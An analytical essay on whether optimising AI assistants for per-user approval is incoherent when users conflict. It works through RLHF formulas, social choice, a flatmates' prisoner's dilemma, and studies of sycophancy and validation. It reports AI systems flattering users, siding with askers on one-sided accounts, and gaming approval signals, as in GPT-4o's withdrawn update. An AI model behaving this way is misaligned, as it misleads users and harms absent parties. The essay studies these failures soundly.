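# Whether optimizing for per-user satisfaction is incoherent when users are in conflict

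## Training on user approval and what "incoherent" could mean

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on approval. People compare answers or click a thumbs-up, and training makes the approved kind of answer more likely. Optimizing for per-user satisfaction means maximizing the approval each user gives to the answers in their own conversation. Users are opposed when nothing can satisfy all their interests or judgements on a matter they share. Pleasing one user may then require an answer that conflicts with the one that pleases another, so the objective of pleasing both can seem incoherent.

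Ana and Ben, who share a flat, are such a pair. Ben promised to be home for a dinner with Ana's parents and arrived two hours late, and Ana told him off in front of them. That night each of them privately describes the evening to the same assistant and asks who was at fault. Ana writes mostly about the lateness, and Ben writes mostly about the scolding. Each rates the reply they get, and neither sees the other's conversation. Ben is the absent party in Ana's conversation, because the answer affects him but he can't rate it.

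People often bring assistants questions like this. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic examined about 639,000 conversations with its assistant Claude and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. About 12% of those concerned relationships. One common pattern in the relationship conversations was that Claude agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong, based only on the user's account.

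### From a thumbs-up to a trained model

Developers usually use ratings to shape an assistant's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores any answer by how much people would prefer it. Finally, they adjust the assistant so that its answers score highly.

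Preferences usually come as comparisons. Someone reads a prompt x and two answers, y and y′, and picks one. For Ana's prompt, y might tell her that Ben was at fault, while y′ might be a candid answer, one that includes her own share of the fault so far as her account shows it. To turn such choices into scores, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every answer a score r and assumes that the chance of someone preferring y to y′ depends only on the gap between the scores:

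P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, converts any gap into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point about 73%, a lead of two about 88%. The reward model itself is a neural network that reads a prompt with an answer and outputs r. Training minimises the average of

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

which is small when the chosen answer has a clear lead. The finished reward model can then score answers that nobody has ever rated.

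A thumbs-up applies to a single answer, so there is no pair to compare. Developers can instead train a classifier to predict the reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with the heart emoji that users can leave on the assistant's messages. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the team built a training set of a million examples, a tenth of which had hearts. They then used the classifier's estimate of the probability of a heart as a reward. This is about as close as published work comes to training directly on per-user satisfaction.

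The last step concerns the policy π, which is the assistant seen as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over answers. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt drawn from a collection, y is the policy's answer, and π₀ is the model before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has drifted from the old one, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and hard optimisation finds answers that score well for bad reasons. When Han and colleagues optimised their model too strongly for hearts, it began ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!"

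If the policy may be any distribution whatever, the best one has an exact formula. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give it in their survey of the field; with β as the price of drifting it reads

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. The proof takes a line. For each prompt the objective can be rewritten as a constant minus β times the divergence of π from π*, and a divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions coincide. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give Ana either answer, and the one that blames Ben scores a single point higher. With β at 1, its probability rises from 50% to 73%. With β at 0.2 it rises above 99%. A modest lean in the ratings can come out of training as a near certainty.

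In this set-up, each prompt and its answer make up a complete episode. As Lambert explains, the standard formulation has no next state that the answer helps to bring about. Ana's conversation and Ben's enter the objective as separate terms in an average, and no term measures whether the two replies agree or what happens in the flat the next morning. Comparisons also determine only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every possible answer to Ana's prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, since Z(x) absorbs the change. The method can therefore work without anyone deciding whether a pleased Ana counts for more than a pleased Ben.

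In real training, the rater is often a paid annotator with no stake in the dinner. Lambert reports an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the replies. Using different people for the two tasks might avoid sycophancy, which is affirming or agreeing with a user beyond what the facts or sound judgement support. Han and colleagues argue instead that the signal ought to come from users, because annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not want what users want.

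Approval is also only one of several training signals. In Han and colleagues' experiment, rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the predicted chance of a heart reaction had a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another. Hearts in a live test rose by 9.7% and 28% respectively, while helpfulness and safety scores declined. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious method for Meta's social chat characters. Annotators' comparisons supplied the main reward, and predictions that a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation were used only to select training examples. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release, and believes that this and other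 changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. For relationship advice, Anthropic has a separate copy of Claude grade pairs of answers against a written constitution, without user ratings.

Maximising per-user satisfaction alone is an idealisation that none of these systems matches. An argument about it applies to a real assistant roughly in proportion to the weight that approval carries in its training, which is hard to know from outside. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how people use Claude, that human feedback still plays a central role in this stage of training, even though companies now add much else.

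### Three kinds of conflict

"Users in conflict" can describe three quite different arrangements, and arguments about one often get carried over to another.

Raters may disagree about one answer to one prompt. Suppose fifty strangers read Ana's account with the same two replies, and thirty prefer the reply that blames Ben while twenty prefer the candid one. A standard reward model treats the fifty as interchangeable and the split as noise around a single true score, so it scores the reply that blames Ben about 0.4 higher. Halpern and colleagues object that when people hold different values, there may be no single true score to recover. Fitting the reward is then a kind of vote, with a voting rule close to the Borda count implicit in the loss function. That places the problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences into a collective decision.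 In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) raise the prior question of who gets to vote. They suggest that it would ideally be everyone the system affects, or a representative sample of them, which would make Ben eligible even though he is not consulted here.

Ana and Ben's case is different because they ask in separate conversations. Each rates replies to a different prompt, so the data may contain no disagreement at all. Their conflict arises because both prompts describe the same dinner, and the training procedure has no record of that. The policy can also treat the two differently, because it assigns a separate distribution over replies to each prompt. But the two are still linked, because one reward model learns from everyone's ratings. If most people who describe a quarrel prefer to hear that they were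 right, the reward model will learn to favour whoever is asking.

A third arrangement arises when several people instruct one agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions as well as giving answers. Say that Ana and Ben both give an agent access to their shared calendar. She tells it to invite her parents back on Saturday, and he tells it to keep Saturday free. Each of them is a principal, a person on whose behalf the agent acts, and this time the agent cannot hand each of them a private version of the outcome. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, write the problem as the choice of a single action a that maximises

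Σ wᵢ Uᵢ(a), subject to a ∈ F

where Uᵢ measures how well the action serves user i, wᵢ is that user's weight, and F is the set of actions that the rules on authority and privacy permit. The weights have to come from outside, for instance from a company's chain of command. Yang and colleagues point out that ordinary training offers no help in finding them. Chat formats usually have one slot for "the user", and RLHF typically reduces preferences to one number, which leaves the model without an explicit representation of who wants what.

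Keeping these cases separate prevents some confusion later. A theorem about combining fifty votes on one reply does not automatically apply to two private chats, in which nobody combines anything. An assistant that tells Ana and Ben what each wants to hear can also avoid their conflict in a way that the calendar agent cannot.

### Four tests of incoherence

The charge of incoherence is ambiguous too. It could mean any of the following:

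1. No maximiser: no policy maximises the objective, so the instruction to do as well as possible picks out nothing.
2. Circularity: the combined preferences run in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A.
3. Contradiction: the answers given to different users cannot all be true.
4. Self-defeat: success with each user leaves all of them worse off by their own lights.

These are independent enough that an objective could pass one and fail another, and different evidence bears on each.

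Whether a maximiser exists is a question for formal analysis alone. "Name the largest whole number" fails because there is no largest whole number. An assistant's objective might fail because better and better policies approach a limit that none of them reaches, or because its constraints exclude every option. For example, if the calendar agent's rules forbid it to disappoint either Ana or Ben about Saturday, its set F is empty. The formula for π* bears on this test. It takes the reward as given, so one has to check whether opposition between users affects any step in the derivation.

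Circularity arises only when several rankings must be merged into one. In the simplest case, three raters rank three replies ABC, BCA and CAB. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Theorems establish when this can happen, and data on real raters show how often it does. Inspecting a trained reward model would not reveal a cycle in the votes, because the model gives each reply a single score, and scores can always be put in order. It is less clear that the test for circularity applies to Ana and Ben, since nobody asks them to rank the same replies to the same prompt.

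The natural way to test whether an assistant contradicts itself is to give one model both sides of a quarrel and compare the replies. Verdicts about who is right or at fault can conflict. If the model tells Ana that the fault was all Ben's and tells Ben that it was all Ana's, at least one reply is false. But it can tell both of them that they had reason to be hurt without contradicting itself, because both may have. Conditional replies are harder to classify. "If he gave you no warning, he was in the wrong" and "if she humiliated you in front of guests, she was in the wrong" can both be correct, though an angry reader is likely to skip the "if". The conversations in which Anthropic found Claude siding with the user can't show whether it contradicts itself, because each contains only one of the two replies needed for a comparison. They can show a separate fault, which is giving a verdict that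 goes beyond the evidence.

Contradictions can also come from voting. Conitzer and colleagues mention the known result that pooled judgements may be logically inconsistent even when every judge is consistent. Suppose three raters agree that Ben is at fault if and only if he promised to be on time and had no good excuse. The first thinks he promised and had no good excuse, the second thinks he promised but had a good excuse, and the third thinks he had no good excuse but never promised. The majority then holds that he promised, that he had no good excuse, and that he was not at fault.

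Self-defeat is the sense of "incoherent" with the longest philosophical history. Adams (1989), discussing the philosopher Derek Parfit, separates two forms of it. A theory is individually self-defeating if a person who tries to achieve the aims it gives them will, on the whole, achieve those aims less well. It is collectively self-defeating, in Parfit's direct sense, if each person's aims are certain to be "worse achieved" when everyone follows it successfully than when nobody does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet.

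When applied to an assistant, the test can detect harm only if it uses a second measure besides the rating. If the rating Ana gives tonight is all that counts, success with Ana cannot leave her worse off, because success just means a high rating. This is why the test refers to users' own lights, such as whether Ana would still endorse the reply next month, or whether she and Ben are on speaking terms if both want that. Parfit's "certain" also sets a standard that no experiment can meet, so the evidence will at best show that such harm is likely, and how large it is.

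That evidence has to come partly from formal models of what each side stands to gain and partly from studies of people. There are early signs that users can approve of responses that are bad by their own standards. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to leave users with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't their own, or actions that go against their values. The worrying patterns included definitive moral judgements about third parties. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, with higher rates in areas like relationships. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential of this kind received thumbs-up at a higher rate than usual. Some users who sent messages that Claude had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

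Such regret, if it is common, points to individual self-defeat, since it concerns one user's own choices. Collective self-defeat needs evidence about two people at once. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides a small clue. In its experiment, people discussed a conflict with a chatbot, and the sycophantic version mentioned the other person less often than the non-sycophantic one and was much less likely to prompt the user to consider that person's perspective. To show that per-user satisfaction is collectively self-defeating, though, a study would have to follow both Ana and Ben, and compare how they fare when each hears what they like with how they fare when neither does.

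## Theory: what the objective rewards when each side asks separately

When Ana and Ben each describe the dinner to an assistant, their accounts reach it as two different prompts. Call them a and b. If these were the only prompts in training and came up equally often, the RLHF objective would be

½ J(a) + ½ J(b)

Here J(x) is the expected reward on prompt x minus the penalty for drift. J(a) depends only on how the policy answers Ana, and J(b) only on how it answers Ben. Improving one cannot lower the other, so the policy that maximises the sum does best in each conversation separately. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the training problem one prompt at a time, and the formula for π* solves it for each prompt. No step in the derivation depends on whether users agree, so the objective has a maximiser however sharply they are opposed.

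How that policy behaves depends on what askers like. In the earlier case, blaming the other person starts out as likely as candour and scores one point higher. If that holds for both Ana and Ben, training raises the chance that both hear the other was at fault from 25% to 53% with β at 1, and to 99% with β at 0.2. Experiments suggest that people tend to prefer answers that take their side. If they preferred candour, training on the same objective would make the assistant candid with both.

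The result also depends on the starting model. Shapira and colleagues show that training changes a behaviour's frequency by an amount that includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the frequency before training. If the starting model sides with the asker only 1% of the time, a one-point lead in reward raises that to just under 3% with β at 1. Under stronger optimisation, with β at 0.2, it rises to 60%. Strong optimisation therefore leads to a model that affirms whoever is asking, but a model that starts with firm judgements of its own can largely keep them under weak optimisation.

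This analysis assumes the policy can answer each prompt independently. A real assistant is one neural network, so adjusting its reply to Ana may shift its reply to Ben. Shapira and colleagues call their version idealised and expect practical training to approximate it. The link between replies matters most when the prompts don't distinguish the askers. If Ana and Ben both pasted in the same neutral account, they would get the same distribution of replies. Every reply would disappoint at least one of them and the average score would fall, but some reply would still have the highest average.

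There is one technical exception, but it would arise even with a single user, so conflict between users doesn't cause it. Without the penalty on drift, the ideal policy always gives the best-liked answer, and a network that gives every answer a nonzero probability can only approach that policy. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) finds the same limit in models that maximise total welfare, and proves that the shortfall shrinks exponentially as the model's parameters grow in magnitude.

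### When two favourable verdicts contradict each other

Klem and Peters (2026) write in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* that favouring both opposing users "requires inconsistent moral judgments". In one of their examples, a 15-year-old got angry because their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the opposing version, the mother describes a much-needed night out with coworkers. Klem and Peters count it as sycophancy if a model clears both the teenager and the mother. They instruct the model to reply only with one of two labels, at fault or not at fault. This makes the answers easy to score, but it prevents the model from making its verdict conditional on the account.

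Such verdicts can be consistent. Suppose the assistant tells Ana "You did nothing wrong, given what you told me", and says the same to Ben. Ben's account mentions that his train broke down and that he sent a message at six. Ana's mentions neither, because she never saw the message. Each reply is a claim about what would follow if that user's account were complete, and both claims can be true. If at least one of them did behave badly, the replies imply only that at least one account is incomplete.

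The phrase "what you told me" prevents a contradiction only when the two accounts differ in substance. If Ana and Ben report the same lateness, missing excuse and scolding, and differ only in emphasis, the phrase refers to the same facts in both conversations. The assistant then contradicts itself if it tells Ana that the fault was all Ben's and tells Ben that it was all Ana's, even if it includes the phrase. Without the phrase, the two verdicts contradict each other even when the accounts differ, because both are about what happened at the same dinner.

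Whether training favours the flat verdict or the conditional one again depends on which the askers prefer. If they rate "he was in the wrong" above "he was in the wrong if he gave you no warning", training favours the flat version, and neither J(a) nor J(b) contains a penalty for clashing with the other reply. The assistant's assertions then contradict each other, but the instruction to produce them is consistent, just as a playwright can write incompatible lines for two characters without writing an incoherent play. When askers like flat verdicts best, no policy can both give each asker the reply they like best and say only true things. A developer who puts truth first can still look for the best-liked reply among the true ones.

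### The two conversations as a prisoner's dilemma

Pleasing both users could also leave both worse off, if they care about more than the reply they get. Suppose the assistant can either validate each user's verdict or be candid. Ana gains 1 if the assistant validates her verdict, and 2 if it is candid with Ben, because candor makes him more likely to apologise. Ben's interests mirror hers. The training signal is 1 for each user whose verdict the assistant validates, so it is highest when the assistant validates both. Each user then gains 1, but each would gain 2 if the assistant were candid with both.

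| Replies (Ana's, Ben's) | Ana's full interests | Ben's full interests | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, V | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| V, C | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| C, V | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| C, C | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Training on this signal leads to (V, V), though Ana and Ben would both prefer (C, C). The interests in the four rows add up to 2, 3, 3 and 4, so the signal ranks the outcomes in the reverse of their order by total interest.

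Measuring what is good for Ana more accurately would not be enough to fix this. She is one point better off with V whatever Ben hears. She gets 3 instead of 2 if the assistant's reply to Ben is candid, and 1 instead of 0 if it isn't. An assistant serving only her full interests would therefore validate her verdict, and one serving only Ben's would validate his.

This is the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, with a validating reply in the place of betrayal. (Amartya Sen's theorem on personal liberty involves a similar clash between what each person controls and what everyone prefers.)

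*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which the prisoners' lawyers choose for them. If both lawyers put their own client first, both clients end up worse off than if neither had. AI assistants loyal to their own users are in the same position as the lawyers. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about AI agents, which may act competently for their own principals and still produce poor results for the group.

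This is collective self-defeat in Parfit's direct sense. He says it may happen when a theory gives different people different aims, how well each person's aims are achieved depends partly on what others do, and no one's choice affects what the others choose. Two assistants that each serve one user can meet all three conditions.

A company that wants the highest total approval across its users, by contrast, has a single aim. Parfit argues that a theory that gives everyone one common aim cannot defeat itself in this way, because if people's acts achieve the aim as well as possible, they have all followed the theory. The company's aim is fully achieved at (V, V), so the charge of self-defeat has to rest on the users' interests. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes among several things an AI system might align with, including a person's instructions,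 revealed preferences and interests. The middle columns of the table are about interests, whereas a thumbs-up is evidence of a revealed preference.

The number of companies also matters. If Ana and Ben use the same assistant, and its policy treats all users alike, it will validate both of their verdicts or neither. Validating both gives them 1 each and validating neither gives them 2 each, so there is no dilemma. John Harsanyi's impartial observer, who doesn't know whether they will be Ana or Ben, would also choose (C, C). The dilemma returns if Ana and Ben use rival products, because a company that switches to candour on its own leaves its user with 0 while the rival's user gets 3.

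### How much depends on the assumed payoffs

The result depends on the assumed payoffs, which come from two numbers: v, what a user gains from hearing that they were right, and a, what they gain when the other person hears a candid answer. The table uses v = 1 and a = 2. Both users do better under (C, C) than under (V, V) exactly when a is larger than v.

If Ana and Ben care only about their own comfort, a is zero, (V, V) is the best outcome for both, and the training signal correctly rewards it. If validation is bad for the person who receives it, perhaps because Ana would rather know what she did wrong, v is negative and a candid reply serves her better whatever reply Ben gets. Her rating would then be a bad guide to her own good, but she and Ben would not face a dilemma. Collective self-defeat requires v to be positive and smaller than a.

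There is some evidence that a is above zero. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that people who had received sycophantic advice were less willing to take steps to repair a conflict, which is a loss for the other person if they want it repaired. Measuring willingness to repair does not show whether that loss exceeds the user's gain.

Living together may also remove the dilemma. Parfit warns that people can seldom know that they face a true two-person case, because outside prisons one person's choice usually affects what the other does later. If Ana apologises tomorrow, Ben may apologise the day after, and the candid reply will have done Ana more good than harm. Parfit thinks dilemmas among many people are far more common, such as a lake where each fisherman catches more by not holding back, but together they deplete the stock. The equivalent for assistants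 would be a population in which each user gains a little from being told they are right, but loses more by living among partners, flatmates and colleagues who have all been told the same. Apologies are less likely to resolve that version, since people who are candid with strangers rarely get candour in return.

A self-defeating theory is not automatically discredited. Parfit considers the view that each person should do what is best for themselves. When everyone follows it in a prisoner's dilemma, everyone ends up worse off than if no one had. He concludes that the theory still does not fail on its own terms, because it is about what is rational for one person, and each person does gain by following it. It would fail on its own terms only as an answer to how everyone should act, such as a code of conduct taught in schools. A training objective looks more like the school code, since a company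 adopts it for all its users at once, so Parfit's defence of self-interest is a poor defence of an assistant whose maker says it serves everyone.

Parfit does hold moral theories to the stricter standard that they must never be directly collectively self-defeating. Budolfson (2024) disputes this in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity*, arguing that morality itself is sometimes self-defeating in this way. On that view, self-defeat is a serious drawback, but even a sound objective might have it.

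### The absent party's loss

With the payoffs in the table, moving Ana's reply from C to V raises her payoff by 1 and lowers Ben's by 2. Ben didn't agree to this loss and gets nothing in return. Economists call such a loss an externality, and Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, use the idea to distinguish two kinds of AI alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on others. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society more broadly, taking into account everyone it affects. An assistant that maximises Ana's satisfaction might achieve direct alignment with her, but her rating doesn't reward social alignment.

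Korinek and Balwit illustrate the difference between direct and social alignment with the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network. The system succeeds but increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, he gave the system too narrow a goal, and direct alignment has failed. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and social alignment has failed. The same distinction applies to companies that train on approval. OpenAI acted like the dismayed Mark when it withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

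Some externalities are acceptable. Korinek and Balwit want society to weigh such harms against the benefits, not to eliminate every harm. Society generally lets competing firms harm each other when consumers benefit. Someone preparing to negotiate a salary may reasonably want an assistant that takes only their side. In the flat example too, if a were half of v, each validating reply would still harm the absent party, but Ana and Ben would both be better off with (V, V) than with (C, C).

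### Incomplete or incoherent

One reply to the charge of incoherence is that the objective merely leaves something out. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, which calls for assistants optimised for long-term well-being, describe training for momentary approval as "an incomplete objective". They add that per-user metrics mostly miss effects on other people. A shop manager who maximises sales and ignores costs may go bankrupt, but the goal is coherent.

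If the objective's only fault is that it leaves out the other user's loss, including that loss should fix it. Suppose the score for Ana's reply also subtracts Ben's loss, weighted by λ, and vice versa. Validating Ana's verdict then scores v − λa more than a candid reply, or 1 − 2λ with the assumed numbers. Training still favours validation when λ is below one half, but picks candour in both conversations, (C, C), when λ is above it.

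This corrected objective still splits into one term per conversation, so both users were worse off because each term counted only one person, not because the objective was split. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' more general model, everyone has a utility for what the AI system does in every situation, and total welfare is a weighted sum of those utilities. Ben's interests can therefore count in the reply to Ana. Someone still has to choose the weights, a question they think standard RLHF largely avoids.

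The objective is therefore better described as incomplete than as incoherent in the sense of self-defeating, though "incomplete" understates the repair it needs. Once λ exceeds one half, the reply that the original objective ranked lower becomes the best one in both conversations. The developer also needs an estimate of Ben's loss, which Ana's rating doesn't provide.

It also matters which gap the developer fills. Anderson and colleagues propose both measuring outcomes over a longer period and adding constraints for harm to others. The longer period helps if validation is bad for Ana herself, but not with the payoffs in the table. If the reward for Ana's reply is how well she is doing next month, validation still earns one point more than candour, whichever reply Ben gets. Training separately on Ben's later welfare has the same result, so measuring each person's well-being more carefully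 still leads to (V, V).

Counting more people's interests, however, does not necessarily remove contradiction. Suppose Ana and Ben care only about their own comfort and nobody else is affected. An objective that counts everyone's welfare in full will then reward validating both their verdicts. If the assistant validates them by telling each person that the other was entirely to blame, at least one of those statements is false, even though no one's interests have suffered. To prevent this, a developer would need a separate requirement of truthfulness and a way to check each reply against what happened at the dinner.

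## Theory: how far being told you are right is zero-sum

In the payoff table, every validating reply was worth one point to whoever received it. But a reply to Ana can mix several kinds of support. It can give a verdict ("Ben was in the wrong"), acknowledge her feelings ("you spent two hours making excuses for him to your parents"), or help repair the friendship ("does he know what that was like?"). These differ considerably in how close they come to being zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses.

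### Verdict, feelings and repair

A verdict comes closest to being zero-sum. If Ana asks how to divide the blame for the spoiled dinner, the shares add up to 100%, so cutting hers from 40% to 10% adds 30 points to everyone else's, which usually means Ben's. But if his train broke down, some of the blame can go to the railway, and Ana and Ben can both get less of it.

Blame has a fixed total only when it is divided into shares. Two people who separately poison the same well can each be fully to blame. Telling Ana that she did something wrong therefore doesn't clear Ben, though she may hear it that way.

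The evening also involved two acts, the lateness and the scolding. Suppose Ana cares three times as much about the lateness as about the scolding, and Ben the reverse. Each person's satisfaction is the share of blame that falls on the other, weighted 3 for the act they care about more and 1 for the other act. Splitting the blame for both acts evenly gives each of them 2 out of a possible 4. Blaming Ben for all of the lateness and Ana for all of the scolding gives each of them 3. Both are happier even though the total blame for each act is unchanged, and an assistant can give both of them this answer without contradicting itself.

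Acknowledging feelings is not zero-sum. Ben's humiliation in front of the guests is no smaller because Ana was hurt too, and an assistant can acknowledge both. Repairing the relationship can also benefit both of them if both want it. But wording often mixes sympathy with judgment. "You had every right to shout at him" sounds sympathetic, but it also implies that the scolding was justified.

### What "you're right" is worth when almost everyone hears it

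A verdict also has value as information, which depends on how often the speaker gives the same verdict to people who don't deserve it. Let p be the chance that a user is right before anyone comments. Let h be how often the speaker says "you're right" to people who are right, and f how often to people who are wrong. Bayes' rule then gives

P(right | told "you're right") = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

If p is 50%, a friend who says "you're right" to 90% of those who are right and 20% of those who are wrong raises the chance that the person is right to 0.45 / 0.55, or 82%. An assistant that says it to 95% and 80% of them, respectively, raises the chance only to 0.475 / 0.875, or 54%. For a given p, this chance depends only on the ratio h/f, which is 4.5 for the friend and about 1.2 for the assistant. At a ratio of 1, the words carry no information.

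The table adds what happens if each speaker says "you're wrong" to everyone else. The rates are invented, and the listeners know them.

| | Friend | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right after "you're right" | 82% | 54% |
| Chance of being right after "you're wrong" | 11% | 20% |
| Average confidence of people who are right | 75% | 53% |
| Average confidence of people who are wrong | 25% | 47% |

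The last two rows average 50% in both columns, and would at any rates of agreement. When people know how often a speaker agrees and reason correctly from it, their average confidence has to match the share of them who are right. Agreeing more freely cannot raise that average and only moves confidence from the people who are right to the people who are wrong. In that sense, well-founded confidence is zero-sum even among strangers who have no conflict with each other.

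People who don't know the rates can all become more confident at once. If everyone treats the assistant's words as if the friend had said them, their average confidence rises to 73%, although only half of them are right. The extra 23 points are error, and some of that error will belong to users on opposite sides of a quarrel. If exactly one side is right, and each reply depends only on whether that user is right, the friend would tell both sides "you're right" in 18% of quarrels and the assistant would in 76%.

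### Whether the comfort survives

If Ana takes comfort in the verdict because she believes it, she should lose most of that comfort when she learns the assistant's rates. A "you're right" from the friend raises her confidence by 32 points, but one from the assistant raises it by only 4.

She may also take comfort in being understood. Acknowledgement shows that the listener took in what she said. A reply that mentions her two hours of excuses to her parents shows this better than "That sounds really hard," which fits everyone and soon means little. An assistant can acknowledge every hurt user in this way without making the acknowledgement worthless, provided each reply is specific and accurate.

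Some clinicians' remarks fit this distinction. For *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), Lee, Zhong and colleagues interviewed 22 mental health experts, some still in training, about chatbot replies to clients who had become withdrawn or dissatisfied. One expert said that constant agreement can feel like "artificial validation", and another that it can feel as if "the system is not listening". Several also disliked replies containing guesses about a client's feelings, because a guess "might be really off". These are experts' judgements about written scenarios, so they don't establish how users feel once they know an assistant agrees with nearly everyone, and some people may still enjoy praise they don't believe.

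### Warmth without endorsement

If acknowledgement and verdict are separate, an assistant should be able to give one without the other. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that scores them separately. It draws on the psychologist Marsha Linehan's idea of validation, in which a listener shows that someone's experience makes sense but can still disagree with that person's conclusions.

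In each of the benchmark's 500 scenarios, one AI model plays a user who sends five messages, often pressing for a particular answer, and another AI model grades the whole conversation. Seven rules concern sycophancy. For example, the assistant should not change its position merely because the user insists, and its praise and blame should fit the evidence. Three more rules concern what Pulipaka and colleagues call calibrated validation: acknowledging what the user shared, representing it accurately, and leaving personal decisions to the user. In their main example, a team lead suspects that a colleague, who is not part of the conversation, missed a deadline on purpose, and tells the assistant "I need you to take my side". In a good reply, the assistant acknowledges the frustration but still says that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent.

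To check that their grader could tell warmth from endorsement, Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two replies to each of 50 requests for advice. Both replies had the same sympathetic opening and the same reasoning, but one reached the conclusion that the facts supported and the other agreed with the user regardless. The grader passed all 50 of the supported replies and failed 48 of the others. A scorer from ELEPHANT, an earlier benchmark that treats emotional validation as one sign of sycophancy, flagged nearly every reply of both kinds. The researchers also wrote 200 deliberately cold replies, of which 6.5% failed on sycophancy and 56.5% failed on calibrated validation.

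They then tested eight models. With an ordinary system prompt, the models failed on sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the relevant scenarios, but seven of them failed on calibrated validation in 5.5% or fewer. Telling the models to put accuracy first cut sycophancy sharply but made them colder. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy failures fell from 64% to 7%, while validation failures rose from 5.5% to 42%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth cut its sycophancy failures from 64% to 25% without making it colder, and three other models improved similarly.

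Most of the conflict between warmth and honesty therefore seems to come from crude instructions. The evidence is limited because Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the combined prompt against their own scoring rules and no real users rated the replies. We therefore don't know whether Ana would like a warm, candid answer as much as a warm verdict in her favour.

The experts interviewed by Lee and colleagues described validation more often than any other strategy. They usually opened with it, then asked questions, explained their reasoning, or worked out a plan with the client. The interviewers also asked about sycophancy, which they defined as affirming a client's views, judgements or preferred course of action. One expert said that it "helps" because the client needed validation at that point. Others objected that it "doesn't challenge thinking", or becomes a problem when the system "just keeps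 agreeing". One wanted challenge to come later, and another thought agreement useful when it supports accountability.

On this view, affirmation is valuable partly for what it makes possible later. A rating of tonight's reply captures the initial affirmation well but may miss the value of a challenge that helps only next week. However, the sample was small and came from one country, and the scenarios involved tension between a client and a chatbot. The experts judged what would help someone like Ana and did not have to consider someone like Ben.

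### What each side needs in order to make up

Research on reconciliation does consider both sides. Shnabel, Ullrich and Nadler (2022) argue in *The needs-based model of reconciliation* that a quarrel harms the two parties differently. The person who was wronged feels weak and disrespected and wants some control back, while the person who did wrong feels morally diminished and wants acceptance. The wrongdoer can meet the first need by apologizing, and the wronged person can meet the second by forgiving. Both can therefore gain, even though one of them has to concede that the other was right.

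In a 2008 experiment by Shnabel and Nadler, 94 Israeli students imagined being either an employee who was demoted after two weeks' leave or the colleague who got their job. The other person then praised either their professional skills, to make them feel capable, or their interpersonal skills, to make them feel accepted, without saying who had been right. The demoted employees tended to be more willing to reconcile after praise for their professional skills, and the promoted colleagues after praise for their interpersonal skills.

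Attempts to replicate the finding have had mixed results. A replication with 144 American students failed to reproduce the effect on willingness to reconcile. Baranski, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, then collected data from 2,738 people through teams at eight universities. They again failed to reproduce the effect with the first replication's materials, but found the predicted interaction with a new story about a student whose roommate replaces them while they are away. Even with the new story, as Shnabel and colleagues acknowledge, the wronged students responded more strongly to acceptance than to empowerment, which the model had not predicted. The evidence that different people need different messages is therefore weaker than the original study suggested.

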